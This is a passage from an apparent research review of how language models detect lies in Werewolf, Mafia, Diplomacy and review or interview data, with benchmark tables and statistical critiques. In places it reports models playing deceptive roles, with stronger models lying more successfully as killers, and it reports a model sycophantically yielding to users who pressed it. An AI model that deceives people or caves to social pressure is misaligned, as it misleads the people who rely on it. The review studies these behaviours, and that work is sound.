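Scoring by role would also count a mafia member who made only true and harmless remarks as an excellent liar, because it would be hard to identify. The score depends on how innocent players behave too. In one game, GPT-4-Turbo named an innocent player, Ronny, partly because he defended himself and directed suspicion at others. If GPT-4o's innocent players often behave like this, its mafia members will be hard to identify however well they lie.

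### Votes and roles in recorded human games

In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 80 televised games of Werewolf played by skilled humans on the show Panda Kill. They stopped each game at a vote, gave a model the public record up to that point, and asked it to take the place of the best player on the side that went on to win. The model chose someone to exile and named the players it thought were on the opposing side.

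| Model | Vote matched the best player's vote | Opponents identified |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.2% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 25.5% | 26.4% |

These are six of the 15 models, including the best and worst on each measure. A model can match a winner's vote without finding a liar. If the wolves won, the best player may have been a wolf, and the vote counted as correct may have been against an innocent villager. Song and colleagues chose this standard because good players sometimes vote against their real beliefs. Naming opponents is closer to lie detection because it is scored against the players' true roles. No model exceeded 62% on that measure.

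Song and colleagues don't report a chance rate for these scores, and the games follow 15 variants of the rules. In a 12-player game with four wolves, a villager who picked four of the other 11 players at random would get about 36% of the picks right on average. GPT-oss-20B may therefore have done no better than guessing.

The study also includes multiple-choice questions about deception, each with nine options. Scores ranged from 23.3% for GPT-5-nano to 69.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while random guessing would score 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead calls for some caution because the researchers used that model to write the questions and options, which people then checked. It did not come first at voting or at naming opponents, where the answers come from the game records.

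Players' speeches can sway a model that only reads the transcript, but persuasive wording explains at most a small part of the errors made by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Song and colleagues replaced the speeches with neutral summaries, which removed lines such as "Vote out P10" that a model might treat as instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score for votes and opponents rose from 49.6% to 52.9%, and GPT-5's from 61.7% to 62.5%.

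### Diplomacy, where lies are rare

Unlike Werewolf, which assigns some players to deceive, Diplomacy lets any of its seven players lie to any other. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a promise of help can be a trap. For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded 12 games between people, containing 17,289 messages. Senders had to mark each message as true or a lie before the chat program delivered it, and recipients then marked whether they believed it. Senders marked about 5% of the messages as lies.

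In the two games held out for testing, recipients caught 42 of 207 lies, a recall of 20%. Their F1 score of 22.5% implies about 124 false alarms and a precision of about 25%. Peskov and colleagues write that people spot 88.3% of lies, but this figure is the accuracy over all 2,475 test messages. Recipients would have been 91.6% accurate if they had trusted every message.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, later tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 of these messages, 80 of them lies. They gave the model each message, the state of the board and the moves that CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, expected the sender to make. Llama flagged 455 messages as lies, but 412 of them were not. Its recall was 55% and its precision 9.5%, barely above the 8% it would have got by flagging every message.

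Llama also flagged 45% of honest messages as deceptive. Its error rates were almost the same as those of WOLF's players. The players' precision was 77% mainly because most of the statements they judged were deceptive.

Many of Llama's false alarms came from treating any departure from CICERO's expected moves as a sign of deception, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves. A stricter method flagged a message only if at least half of the promised moves differed from CICERO's predictions. It raised precision to 14.7% but caught only 6.5% of lies.

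Wongkamjan and colleagues got much better precision from a detector called CTRL-D, which looks for offers that are too good to be true. It uses CICERO's estimate, *u*, of how well a player will do after a given set of moves. Suppose player *j* proposes a plan to player *i*. Let *â* stand for the moves in the proposal and *a* for the moves each player would otherwise make. CTRL-D calculates three differences:

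- Bait = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ), what the recipient gains by accepting if the proposer keeps its word
- Switch = *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), what the recipient loses by accepting if the proposer breaks its word
- Edge = *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), what the proposer gains if the recipient accepts and the proposer follows its own plan

A small neural network combines these numbers with a representation of the message's text. The next table compares CTRL-D with the human recipients and Llama.

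| Judge | Messages | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recipients | 2,475 | about 166 | about 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct judgment | 1,000 | 455 | 9.5% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing moves | 1,000 | about 34 | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| CTRL-D | 1,000 | 20 | 95% | 24% |

The 95% comes from 19 correct flags out of 20, so the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. Precision was 73% on a larger collection of games between people and CICERO, where reviewers compared promises with the moves that followed. In the smaller dataset, CTRL-D missed 61 of the 80 lies. It had no specific proposal to analyse in 41 of those 61 messages, so a player who lied about friendship or loyalty could easily go undetected.

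Wongkamjan and colleagues trained CTRL-D on Diplomacy messages and gave it a strong player's estimates of the stakes, while Llama is a small model from 2024 that had no such training. CTRL-D's advantage therefore does not show that language models in general are poor at detecting lies in transcripts. The results do suggest that what a speaker stands to gain can be a better guide to whether a message is a lie than its wording.

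### Readers compared with players

Scores on different detection tasks can't be compared directly, because guessing succeeds more often in some tasks than in others. Naming at least one of two mafia members 52% of the time is about 9 percentage points better than guessing, which would succeed about 43% of the time, while identifying the side behind a speech 61% of the time is 11 points better than the 50% expected from guessing. *SocialGym* (2026), a set of tests that includes six hidden-role games, allows for such differences by comparing players' votes with a chance rate that changes as players leave.

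Balanced accuracy puts guessing at 50% in every row of the next table, but it still doesn't make the rows equivalent.

| Judge | Evidence | Correct answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in WOLF | The debate so far | Speaker's label | 57% |
| Players in *Triadic Werewolf* | The debate so far | Speaker's label, which nearly matches role | roughly 77–92% |
| Human recipients in Diplomacy | Their own conversations and the board | Sender's label | 57% |
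| Llama 3.1 8B, direct judgment | A message, the board and expected moves | Sender's label | 55% |
| CTRL-D | A message and estimated stakes | Sender's label | 62% |
| Readers tested by Cui and colleagues | One speech and four examples | Speaker's role | 61–70% |

The best model that only reads Werewolf speeches scores higher than CTRL-D, but CTRL-D's accusations are correct far more often. Players in *Triadic Werewolf* also scored high, but they heard more of the debate than the readers did, and some were Werewolves who knew who their partner was, so their scores don't show that playing helps. In nearly every case, readers and players also judged different speakers.

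Peskov and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because their detector and the human recipients judged the same messages and were scored against the same labels. The detector was an older kind of neural network, trained on nine of the games. Its input included the conversation and each player's points, but not the messages either player sent to others. It caught 38 of the 207 lies, compared with 42 for the recipients.

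The network and the recipients mostly caught different lies, with only ten in common. The network was better at catching vague excuses and grand promises about the future, while the recipients were better at catching claims they could check by asking another player. Neither caught the remaining 137 lies, about two thirds of the total.

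## Experiments outside games: leaning towards belief or disbelief

Outside games, researchers usually give a model one statement by a real person, such as a hotel review or an interview answer, and ask whether it is true or a lie. The model has no opponents and no vote to win. Models have believed nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on the model, the wording of the question and the kind of statement. These factors affected how many statements the models called lies much more than how well they distinguished lies from truths.

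### The human benchmark

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. They are usually right, because most of what people tell each other is honest, but the presumption also makes them miss many lies. In Higley (2025), *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, the communication researcher David Markowitz adds that constant doubt would take a lot of effort and strain relationships.

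The standard figures for people come from Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies. According to the summary in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, people without special training judged 54% of statements correctly. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies, and called about 57% of all statements true. The 394 judgments in *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* show a similar pattern, with 52% correct and 67% of statements called true.

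*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reviews research showing that people who generally trust others are more inclined to call statements true, but are no better or worse at spotting lies. A person's readiness to believe others can therefore vary independently of their ability to detect lies.

### From near-total belief to suspicion

Early chatbots leaned much further towards belief than people do. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People called 59–64% of statements true and were right 50–53% of the time. The models called 67–99% true, depending on the prompt. These models are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

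Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, repeated the test with eight later models and 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. Each model judged every review under three prompts, making 4,800 judgments. The neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. The second warned that the text "might be deceptive or truthful", and the third told the model that half the reviews were deceptive. The table gives the share of truths and the share of lies that six of the models recognised.

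| Model | Neutral: truths / lies | Warned: truths / lies | Told half are lies: truths / lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% / 10% | 98% / 12% | 97% / 27% |
| o4-mini | 96% / 7% | 98% / 8% | 85% / 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% / 10% | 80% / 42% | 81% / 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% / 53% | 39% / 80% | 52% / 74% |
| o3 | 75% / 59% | 74% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% / 52% | 53% / 50% | 22% / 79% |

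The warning reduced the share of reviews that Claude 3.7 Sonnet called true from 67% to 29%, even though it adds little information to the neutral prompt, which already raises the possibility of lying. Claude caught many more lies but also rejected most of the honest reviews, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. The same warning raised o3's accuracy from 67% to 74.5%, although with 200 reviews a gain of that size could be due to chance.

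Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, believe less readily than other models but more readily than people. On average, the three reasoning models in their main comparison called 59% of reviews true, compared with 71% for the three other models. But the reasoning models were more believing than people only with the neutral prompt, where they called an average of 72% of reviews true and people called 64% true. When told that half the reviews were fake, the reasoning models called 57% true and people 59%. DeepSeek-R1 also raised the neutral average by a lot, calling 92.5% of reviews true, while o3 called fewer true than people did.

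They also interpret high accuracy on truths with low accuracy on lies as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Sycophancy is hard to infer from these results, because the prompts contained no opinion for the model to agree with. A model that assumed most reviews were genuine would make the same errors.

### When the speaker denies cheating

A model can also lean heavily towards disbelief. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. Higley reports that in short interrogations about cheating in a game, the model identified 85.8% of the liars but only 19.5% of the honest speakers.

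When people gave ordinary opinions about their friends, the same model called 71.7% of statements true and was right 57.7% of the time. If half of those statements were lies, it recognised about 79% of the truths and 36% of the lies. The model leaned towards belief here, unlike when the statements were about a suspected offence.

How much harm the suspicion does depends on how many speakers lie. If half of them do, Gemini's accuracy in the interrogations is

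0.5 × 85.8% + 0.5 × 19.5% = 53%

If one in ten lies, it is

0.1 × 85.8% + 0.9 × 19.5% = 26%

In a group of 100 people with ten liars, Gemini would catch about nine of the liars and wrongly accuse 72 of the 90 others. The next table applies the same calculation to the average person in Bond and DePaulo's analysis and to two strategies that need no judgment. One of the proportions of lies it covers is 72%, the share of WOLF's judgments that were about deceptive statements.

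| Judge | 72% lie | 50% lie | 10% lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, interrogations | 67% | 53% | 26% |
| Average person | 51% | 54% | 60% |
| Believes everyone | 28% | 50% | 90% |
| Accuses everyone | 72% | 50% | 10% |

Gemini's error rates are the same in every column, but it looks much better than people when most speakers lie and much worse when few do. Markowitz and Levine found such a low score in practice. Gemini was right only 15.9% of the time when they gave it a realistic share of liars in interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy.

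Longer recordings did not help. Accuracy was 42.7% on interviews averaging just over two minutes, according to a news report by Cohen, *Can AI detect when a person is lying*. These interviews may also have differed from the short interrogations in other ways, such as the questions asked, so length may not be the cause. If about 35% of the speakers lied, Gemini's error rates from the short interrogations would produce the same 42.7%. If half of them lied, a tendency to suspect lying could not by itself lower accuracy below 50%, so either the result was chance or Gemini treated some signs of honesty as signs of lying.

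Cohen writes that personas, such as an FBI analyst or a first-year student, changed how suspicious Gemini was without improving its accuracy. But Markowitz and Levine, who ran the experiments and are therefore the better source, report in a later paper, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), that the personas had no meaningful effect on either accuracy or lean.

### A shifted threshold or better discrimination?

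A judge can catch more lies by telling them apart from truths more reliably, or by accusing more people. Signal detection theory separates these with two numbers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of lies that the judge flags, and F is the share of truths it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge tells lies from truths, and zero is no better than guessing. The criterion, c, is the judge's threshold for calling something a lie, which is positive if it needs strong evidence and negative if it accuses readily.

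In the interrogations, Gemini accused 85.8% of liars (H) and 80.5% of honest speakers (F), so d′ = 1.07 − 0.86 = 0.21. The average person accuses 47% of liars and 39% of honest speakers, so d′ = −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20. Gemini was about as good as a person at telling lies from truth, but its threshold for accusing was lower, at −0.97 compared with 0.18. If the average person lowered their threshold until they accused 80.5% of honest speakers, they would catch about 86% of liars, as Gemini did. This comparison is rough because Gemini judged one set of interviews, while the human average covers hundreds of studies.

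The same calculation gives a different picture of some of the models tested by Barkett and colleagues.

| Judge | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players in WOLF | 57% | 44% | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4.1, neutral | 10% | 1% | 1.04 | 1.80 |
| o3, neutral | 59% | 25% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| o3, warned | 75% | 26% | 1.32 | −0.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neutral | 53% | 14% | 1.16 | 0.50 |
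| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, warned | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |

On the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1 judged 54.5% of the reviews correctly and o3 judged 67% correctly, but their sensitivities (d′) are close. GPT-4.1 flagged so few reviews that its accuracy could hardly rise above 50%, however well it could tell honest reviews from dishonest ones. Its d′ is uncertain because it flagged only one of the 100 honest reviews, and flagging a second would have lowered d′ to about 0.77.

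A very high threshold for calling a statement a lie can also make a prompt look more helpful than it is. Barkett and colleagues reproduce pooled rates for the older models tested by Markowitz and Hancock. Telling those models that half the statements were lies raised the share of lies they caught from 1% to 45%, and their accuracy from 51% to 61%. Most of the apparent improvement came from a less extreme threshold, since d′ rose only from about 0.50 to 0.64.

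Prompts may affect a model's sensitivity as well as its threshold. When the prompt mentioned deception, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sensitivity fell by half, a drop slightly larger than chance would usually produce with so few reviews.

### Seven theories, one set of statements

Markowitz and Levine (2026) ran a more direct test by changing the advice in the prompt while keeping the statements the same. They gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements came from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court trials and two sets of cheating interviews. Each prompt explained one of seven theories of deception, and half the runs also included passages from academic work on that theory. The models made 39,200 judgments in total.

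Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as for people. But 59% of the statements were true, which favours a model that believes most of them. The balanced accuracy in the last column of the table corrects for this.

| Theory in the prompt | Main idea | Called true | Truths recognised | Lies caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest, and belief is the default | 88% | 89% | 13% | 51% |
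| Information manipulation theory | Liars secretly break the norms of conversation, mostly by omission | 68% | 68% | 31% | 49% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Deception develops as speaker and listener interact | 59% | 58% | 40% | 49% |
| Four-factor theory | Arousal, emotion, mental effort and self-control give liars away | 58% | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Leakage | Hidden emotions show in faces and behaviour | 56% | 58% | 47% | 52% |
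| Details and complications | Honest accounts contain more of both | 47% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Verifiability approach | Honest people offer details that others could check | 32% | 39% | 78% | 59% |

Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories mostly gave the models a rule to apply when they had little evidence, rather than more information about the statements. The first five rows fit that conclusion closely, since the share of statements the models called true ranges from 56% to 88% but balanced accuracy varies by about three points.

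The effect is especially clear in one set of cheating interviews, with 94 honest speakers and 18 liars, which the models judged without the academic passages. They called 25% of the speakers honest when the prompt contained the leakage theory and 84% when it contained truth-default theory. Raw accuracy rose from 33% to 74%, but only because the models trusted more people in a group that was mostly honest. Balanced accuracy was 51% with both theories.

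The last two theories in the table describe features of wording that a model can look for in a text, and both raised balanced accuracy to about 60%. So telling a model what to look for may slightly improve its ability to distinguish lies from truth, even if telling it how much to trust people does not. But the benefit depended on the material. Without the academic passages, the details-and-complications prompt gave 71% accuracy on hotel reviews but only 52% on opinions about friends.

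Every run in the study included one of the seven theories, since even the runs without academic passages described the theory in the prompt. The results therefore compare the theories with one another but don't show how each changed a model's usual judgment. Levine's own theory was among the seven, but he took no part in building the prompts or analysing the results.

### Warnings and accusations in games

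In Werewolf, a model is warned that enemies are present and asked to find them. The experiments above suggest that this can make the model more willing to accuse someone without making it better at telling lies from truths. This is an inference, since none of the game studies discussed here tested the same statements with and without the warning.

A rational judge should need less evidence to suspect a lie when lies are more common, so lowering the threshold is not in itself a mistake. But models may overreact, as some evidence from a different task suggests. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, and told them how common AI texts were. If that share rises from 50% to 80%, the odds that a text comes from an AI should quadruple. Models trained only to predict text adjusted their odds too little, while most of those further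 trained as assistants adjusted them too much. If assistants treat warnings about liars in the same way, a Werewolf prompt could make them more suspicious than two enemies in eight would justify.

Social pressure can also move the threshold of current models. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to users who disagreed with it. Across four kinds of pressure, it gave in to 40–83% of users who were right and 3–21% of those who were wrong. Its threshold ranged from 1.08 to −0.07, while its sensitivity stayed between 1.58 and 1.72. With a neutral message, its sensitivity was only about 0.7, though that estimate is very uncertain. The users were not necessarily lying, so this is only an analogy for a debate in which players press each other to change their minds.

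Experiments with accusations come closer to what happens in a game. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* found that a direct accusation moved models' ratings of the accused player towards wolf by 0.98 points on the six-point range when the accuser was honest, and by 0.74 when the accuser was a wolf. In a debate full of accusations, models' suspicion of many players could therefore rise whether or not those players were lying.

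Warnings do not make every model quick to accuse. GPT-oss flagged few of the wolves' speeches when Cui and colleagues gave it no examples, and WOLF's players were close to neutral, with a threshold of −0.02. Games also provide evidence that a single review or interview lacks, such as votes, deaths and a Seer's findings. Markowitz and Levine name evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception, and neither was available in their 2026 tests. More talk could help players tell lies from truth in a game by bringing out evidence. But it could also just make them more suspicious of everyone, which is one possible reason WOLF's observers flag more statements in later rounds.

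## Do more rounds and longer dialogue improve detection?

Detection tends to improve when extra rounds add votes, deaths or revealed roles, or when a player shares private information with the others. Longer dialogue also gives observers more statements to judge, but there is much less evidence that extra talk helps by itself, and liars can use the extra time too.

The main claim that longer interaction improves detection comes from WOLF. Agarwal and colleagues report that average suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% in early rounds to 62% by the end, or 1.6 percentage points a round, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stayed at 44–46%. The share of observers flagging a statement as deceptive rose from 35% to 47%. They conclude that longer interaction "improves recall against liars without compounding errors against truthful roles", but the published figures do not establish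 either part of that conclusion.

### Did recall improve in WOLF?

Agarwal and colleagues do not report recall by round. Observers flagged more statements as games went on, so recall probably rose, but false accusations may have risen too. Both would rise if observers became more willing to flag statements without getting better at telling deceptive ones from honest ones. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, with WOLF's overall sensitivity (a d′ of 0.33) and 72% of statements deceptive, an increase in flags from 35% to 47% of statements would raise recall from 38% to 51% and the false positive rate from 27% to 38%.

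Suspicion of Villagers stayed flat, which counts against this explanation, because observers who had become more willing to accuse should have rated everyone as more suspicious. Flags can also rise because honest players leave the game, so Werewolves make up more of the remaining speakers. The overall flag rate can't show which of these happened, as some made-up numbers illustrate.

| | Werewolves' statements flagged | Other statements flagged | All statements flagged |
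|---|---|---|---|
| First debate, two Werewolves among seven players | 48% | 30% | 35% |
| Late debate, two among five, if only Werewolves draw more flags | 73% | 30% | 47% |
| Late debate, two among five, if everyone draws more flags | 58% | 40% | 47% |

The published rise is consistent with both versions of the late debate, the one in which observers flag no more of the honest players' statements than before and the one in which they flag a third more.

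It would be reasonable for suspicion to grow somewhat even if nobody had noticed a lie. With seven players alive, an honest player knows that two of the other six are Werewolves, so each has a 33% chance of being one. If five players remain and both Werewolves are among them, that chance is 50%.

### The late rounds come from few games

At 1.6 points a round, a ten-point rise takes about six rounds, but WOLF's games averaged only 3.4 nights and 2.6 votes. A game can't reach a fifth day if the Werewolves kill someone every night, so it reaches a sixth or seventh round only if the Doctor saves several victims. Perhaps one game in 20 lasted six nights, based on the average and spread that Agarwal and colleagues report.

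The paper reports a standard error of 1.2 points for the final Werewolf figure and treats its results as averages over 100 games. That implies a standard deviation of about 12 points between games. If only five games lasted long enough to contribute to the final figure, the standard error would be over five points, and the 95% margin of error would be at least as large as the whole rise.

Late-round averages also depend on which players survive. Among honest players, the village is most likely to exile those it suspects most, which removes their scores from the average. Suppose six honest players have suspicion scores of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 55% and 65%, which average 45%. If the village exiles the player with the 65% score, the other five average 41%. If the average is 45% again in the next round, suspicion of the survivors has risen by four points, even though the average is the same as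 before the exile. Night kills could have the opposite effect if the Werewolves choose victims whom everyone trusts.

Average suspicion can also stay flat while suspicion of one player grows. If suspicion of one Villager rises from 45% to 75% while suspicion of the other three falls from 45% to 35%, the average for Villagers is still 45%, but an innocent player is now the clear favourite for exile.

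The trend also conflicts with other figures in the same paper:

- The Doctor's flat line is far below the Doctor's average in the table by role, as noted earlier.
- The trend leaves out the Seer, who drew more suspicion on average than the Werewolves did. So even a flat line for Villagers and the Doctor would not cover all the honest roles.
- Flag rates between 35% and 47% can't average 53%, the rate in the 1,711 judgments that Agarwal and colleagues scored for accuracy.
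- In the end-of-game ratings, the simple average across the roles doing the rating is 52.7% for Werewolves and 52.4% for Villagers. The trend ends with a gap of about 17 points.

The tables may cover different batches of games, which would explain some of these conflicts. In that case, the rise appears in one batch but not another, so it is weak evidence that longer play exposes Werewolves.

### Three ways errors can compound

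Errors against honest players can compound in three ways. An observer's suspicion of one player can grow from round to round, other players can treat a false accusation as evidence, and a wrongful exile can weaken the honest side in the next vote. The trend in WOLF is relevant only to growing suspicion, and its method of updating scores limits how far old mistakes can carry over.

In WOLF's running suspicion score, the latest rating counts for 70%, the one before it for 21%, and the one before that for 6.3%, so the last three ratings carry 97% of the weight. If an observer who usually rates a player's statements 0.45 misreads an honest remark and rates it 0.9, the mistake immediately adds 0.315 to the score. Its effect shrinks to 0.095 after one more statement, 0.028 after two, and less than 0.01 after three.

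If the weights were reversed and the latest rating counted for only 30%, the mistake would still add nearly 0.05 after three more statements. So if the trend uses these smoothed scores, the flat lines for honest players partly reflect the weight Agarwal and colleagues chose. The effect is small in a short game, because an average game has about 32 statements among eight players, or about four each, and three statements are most of what a player says. It matters more in the long games that the late-round data come from.

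This weighting can't prevent an observer from repeating a mistake. If the observer rates a player's next remark as more suspicious because the player seemed evasive yesterday, the old suspicion becomes part of the latest rating, which gets 70% of the weight.

A weighted average also prevents good evidence from building up, because it can never be higher than the highest rating in it. An observer that rates ten statements in a row at 0.55 ends with a score of about 0.55, even though ten independent signs of lying should make it more confident than one. The score therefore rises only if new statements get higher ratings.

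False accusations can spread because listeners may count one piece of evidence several times. At WOLF's error rates, players flag 57% of deceptive statements and 44% of honest ones, so a flag is 1.3 times as likely for a deceptive statement. If a listener in the first debate of a seven-player game treats one player's flag as equally strong evidence that the target is a Werewolf, their estimate of that chance should rise from 33% to 39%. Suppose the four other players then repeat the accusation because they heard it. They add no evidence, and two of the five accusers may be Werewolves, but a listener who treats the five accusations as independent will raise the estimate to 65%.

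Models respond to unfounded accusations. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, a wolf's accusation moved opinion against its target about three quarters as far as an honest player's did. WOLF does not measure how accusations spread. Researchers could test whether they spread by comparing observers who hear an accusation with observers who read the same debate without it.

### What a wrongful exile costs

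With two Werewolves among eight players and no successful protection, the village loses if it wrongly exiles two players, and even one wrongful exile greatly reduces its chances. If the village exiled a random player every day and the Doctor never saved anyone, it would win 23% of games, but its chances would depend heavily on the first exile.

If the first exile removes a Werewolf, four honest players face the other one after the next night. The village has a one-in-five chance of exiling it that day. If it fails, it has a one-in-three chance the day after, when only three players remain. Its chance of winning is

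1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 47%

If the first exile removes an honest player, three honest players face two Werewolves after the next night. The village must now exile a Werewolf on each of the next two days:

2/5 × 1/3 = 13%

Exiling nobody on the first day doesn't help this village. It would still need two correct exiles in a row, but from larger groups, so its chance would be 2/6 × 1/4, or 8%.

When the village exiles an innocent player, the moderator reveals that player's role, so the survivors learn that the vote was a mistake. If they pay attention, they can recover some of the loss by using the mistake as evidence and looking again at who pushed for the vote.

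In WOLF, Werewolves won 70 of 100 games, Villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The village won 12.5% of decided games, a lower share than the random village above, even though it had a Seer and a Doctor. The comparison is rough because WOLF requires a majority to exile anyone, and Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often votes failed or removed the wrong player. Win rates also depend on much besides lie detection. Still, if suspicion of Werewolves did grow over the rounds, it rarely grew soon enough or far enough for the village to win.

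### How far weak judgments add up

In principle, an observer that is only slightly better than chance can become nearly certain by combining many independent judgments. Suppose a player either lies in every statement or never lies, and the two are equally likely at the start. At WOLF's rates, each flag multiplies the odds that the player is a liar by 0.57/0.44, or about 1.30, and each judgment without a flag multiplies them by 0.43/0.56, or about 0.77.

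If the player is a liar, 57% of judgments will be flags and 43% will not. The average change in the natural logarithm of the odds is

0.57 × ln(0.57/0.44) + 0.43 × ln(0.43/0.56) ≈ 0.034

Going from even odds to 10 to 1 requires a total change in log odds of ln 10, or 2.30, which takes about 67 judgments at WOLF's unrounded rates. Starting from the odds in a first debate, where two of the six other players are Werewolves, it takes about 87.

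These are averages, and individual results still vary by chance. After 67 judgments, about one in seven liars would still look more likely to be honest, and the same proportion of honest players would look more likely to be lying.

An average WOLF game has far fewer judgments. Each player makes about four statements, so one observer's judgments would raise the chance that a liar is lying from 50% to only about 53%. If all seven other players heard all four statements and pooled their judgments, they would have 28, which would raise the chance to about 72% if the judgments were independent.

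But those 28 judgments are not independent. The observers all run on the same model and read the same words, so if that model tends to mistake a certain kind of hesitation for lying, several observers are likely to make the same mistake. Statisticians estimate the number of independent judgments that *n* correlated ones are worth with this formula, where *r* is the correlation between any two of them:

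*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Agarwal and colleagues do not report the correlation. If it were 0.5, for example, seven observers would be equivalent to 1.75 independent ones. The 28 judgments would be equivalent to seven independent ones, and the chance would rise to only about 56%. No number of observers with this correlation could be equivalent to more than two independent ones.

Listening to the same player for longer has a similar drawback. An honest player with an evasive manner will probably sound evasive in every round. Its fourth vague answer adds little evidence to the first three, but an observer may treat all four as separate signs of guilt.

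### More speeches from the same player

Cui and colleagues scored each player's speeches for words of emotional emphasis and tested whether the scores distinguished wolves from villagers better as a player said more. The AUC was 0.559 for a player's first speech, 0.586 for the first two combined and 0.642 for the first three.

The AUC measures how well a word count separates the roles, and the difference in that count depends almost entirely on the Chinese word *tai* ("too"). This crude clue can separate the roles better over several speeches, but no model judged the speeches, so the result doesn't show that a listening model would notice it.

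If each speech added independent evidence of equal strength, a first-speech AUC of 0.559 would rise to about 0.583 with two speeches and 0.601 with three. The observed AUC for two speeches almost exactly matches this prediction. The AUC for three is higher than predicted, which could be due to chance or to something other than accumulating evidence.

One possibility is that the wolves' later speeches differ more from the villagers'. The difference for single speeches, converted to an AUC, was about 0.56 in the first round and 0.60 from the third round on. The gap in dictionary hits per 100 words widened for nine of the 12 models. It roughly doubled for Gemini 3 Flash, from 0.245 to 0.508, but nearly disappeared for Kimi K2.5, falling from 0.187 to 0.031.

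Another possibility is that the groups of speakers differ. The three-speech result includes only players who spoke at least three times, and wolves voted out early are missing from later rounds. Cui and colleagues therefore warn that the higher AUC can't be attributed to accumulated speech alone. Following the same players from their first speech to their third would remove this problem.

### Talk that carries new information

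Discussion can help a great deal when one player knows something the others don't. O'Gara (2023) showed this early with *Hoodwinked*, a text-based murder game played by language models that are now long out of date. Players search a house for a key while one of them secretly kills the others. After each murder, every survivor makes one statement, and then they vote on whom to banish. Players who were in the room during the murder know who the killer is.

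O'Gara ran 100 games with discussion and 100 without for each of two models.

| Model | Killer banished without discussion | Killer banished with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 43% |

The gain for GPT-3 Curie is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain for GPT-3.5 could be. Players who had not seen the murder benefited most, becoming 22 percentage points more likely to vote for the killer after a discussion. This is consistent with witnesses passing on what they saw.

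Discussion lowered the rate at which GPT-3 Curie's witnesses voted for the killer from 82% to 70%. The witnesses already knew who the killer was, so discussion could only confuse them or give the killer a chance to deny the killing. GPT-3.5's witnesses always voted correctly, with or without discussion.

These results compare one round of talk with none. A second or third round might bring out more facts, but once every witness has spoken, further talk mostly gives the killer more chances to raise doubts. The outcome also depends on how well the killer lies. Killers played by models with higher scores on standard tests were banished in 36% of games, compared with 51% for weaker models. The difference came mainly from the votes of players who had seen nothing.

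Extra days in Mafia also bring new facts, through votes and deaths as well as speech. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of games between models and tried to name a mafia member. Its success rate rose from 11 points below chance after the first day to 17 points above chance after the third. This is the clearest sign that a model can use a longer record, but three of the 35 games ended before the third day, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the speeches from that of the votes and deaths. Testing a model on the speeches alone, or on the votes and deaths alone, would show which helped.

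### The advantage of speaking last

Mini-Mafia always has two rounds of discussion in random speaking order, so it can't show what a third round would do. But speaking order affected the outcome even with the number of rounds fixed. Across 14,000 games, Costa and Vicente found that the mafioso's win rate was 6.0 percentage points above its overall rate when it spoke last, and the detective's was 7.1 points above. Speaking last made almost no difference for the villager, who has no secret to reveal or hide.

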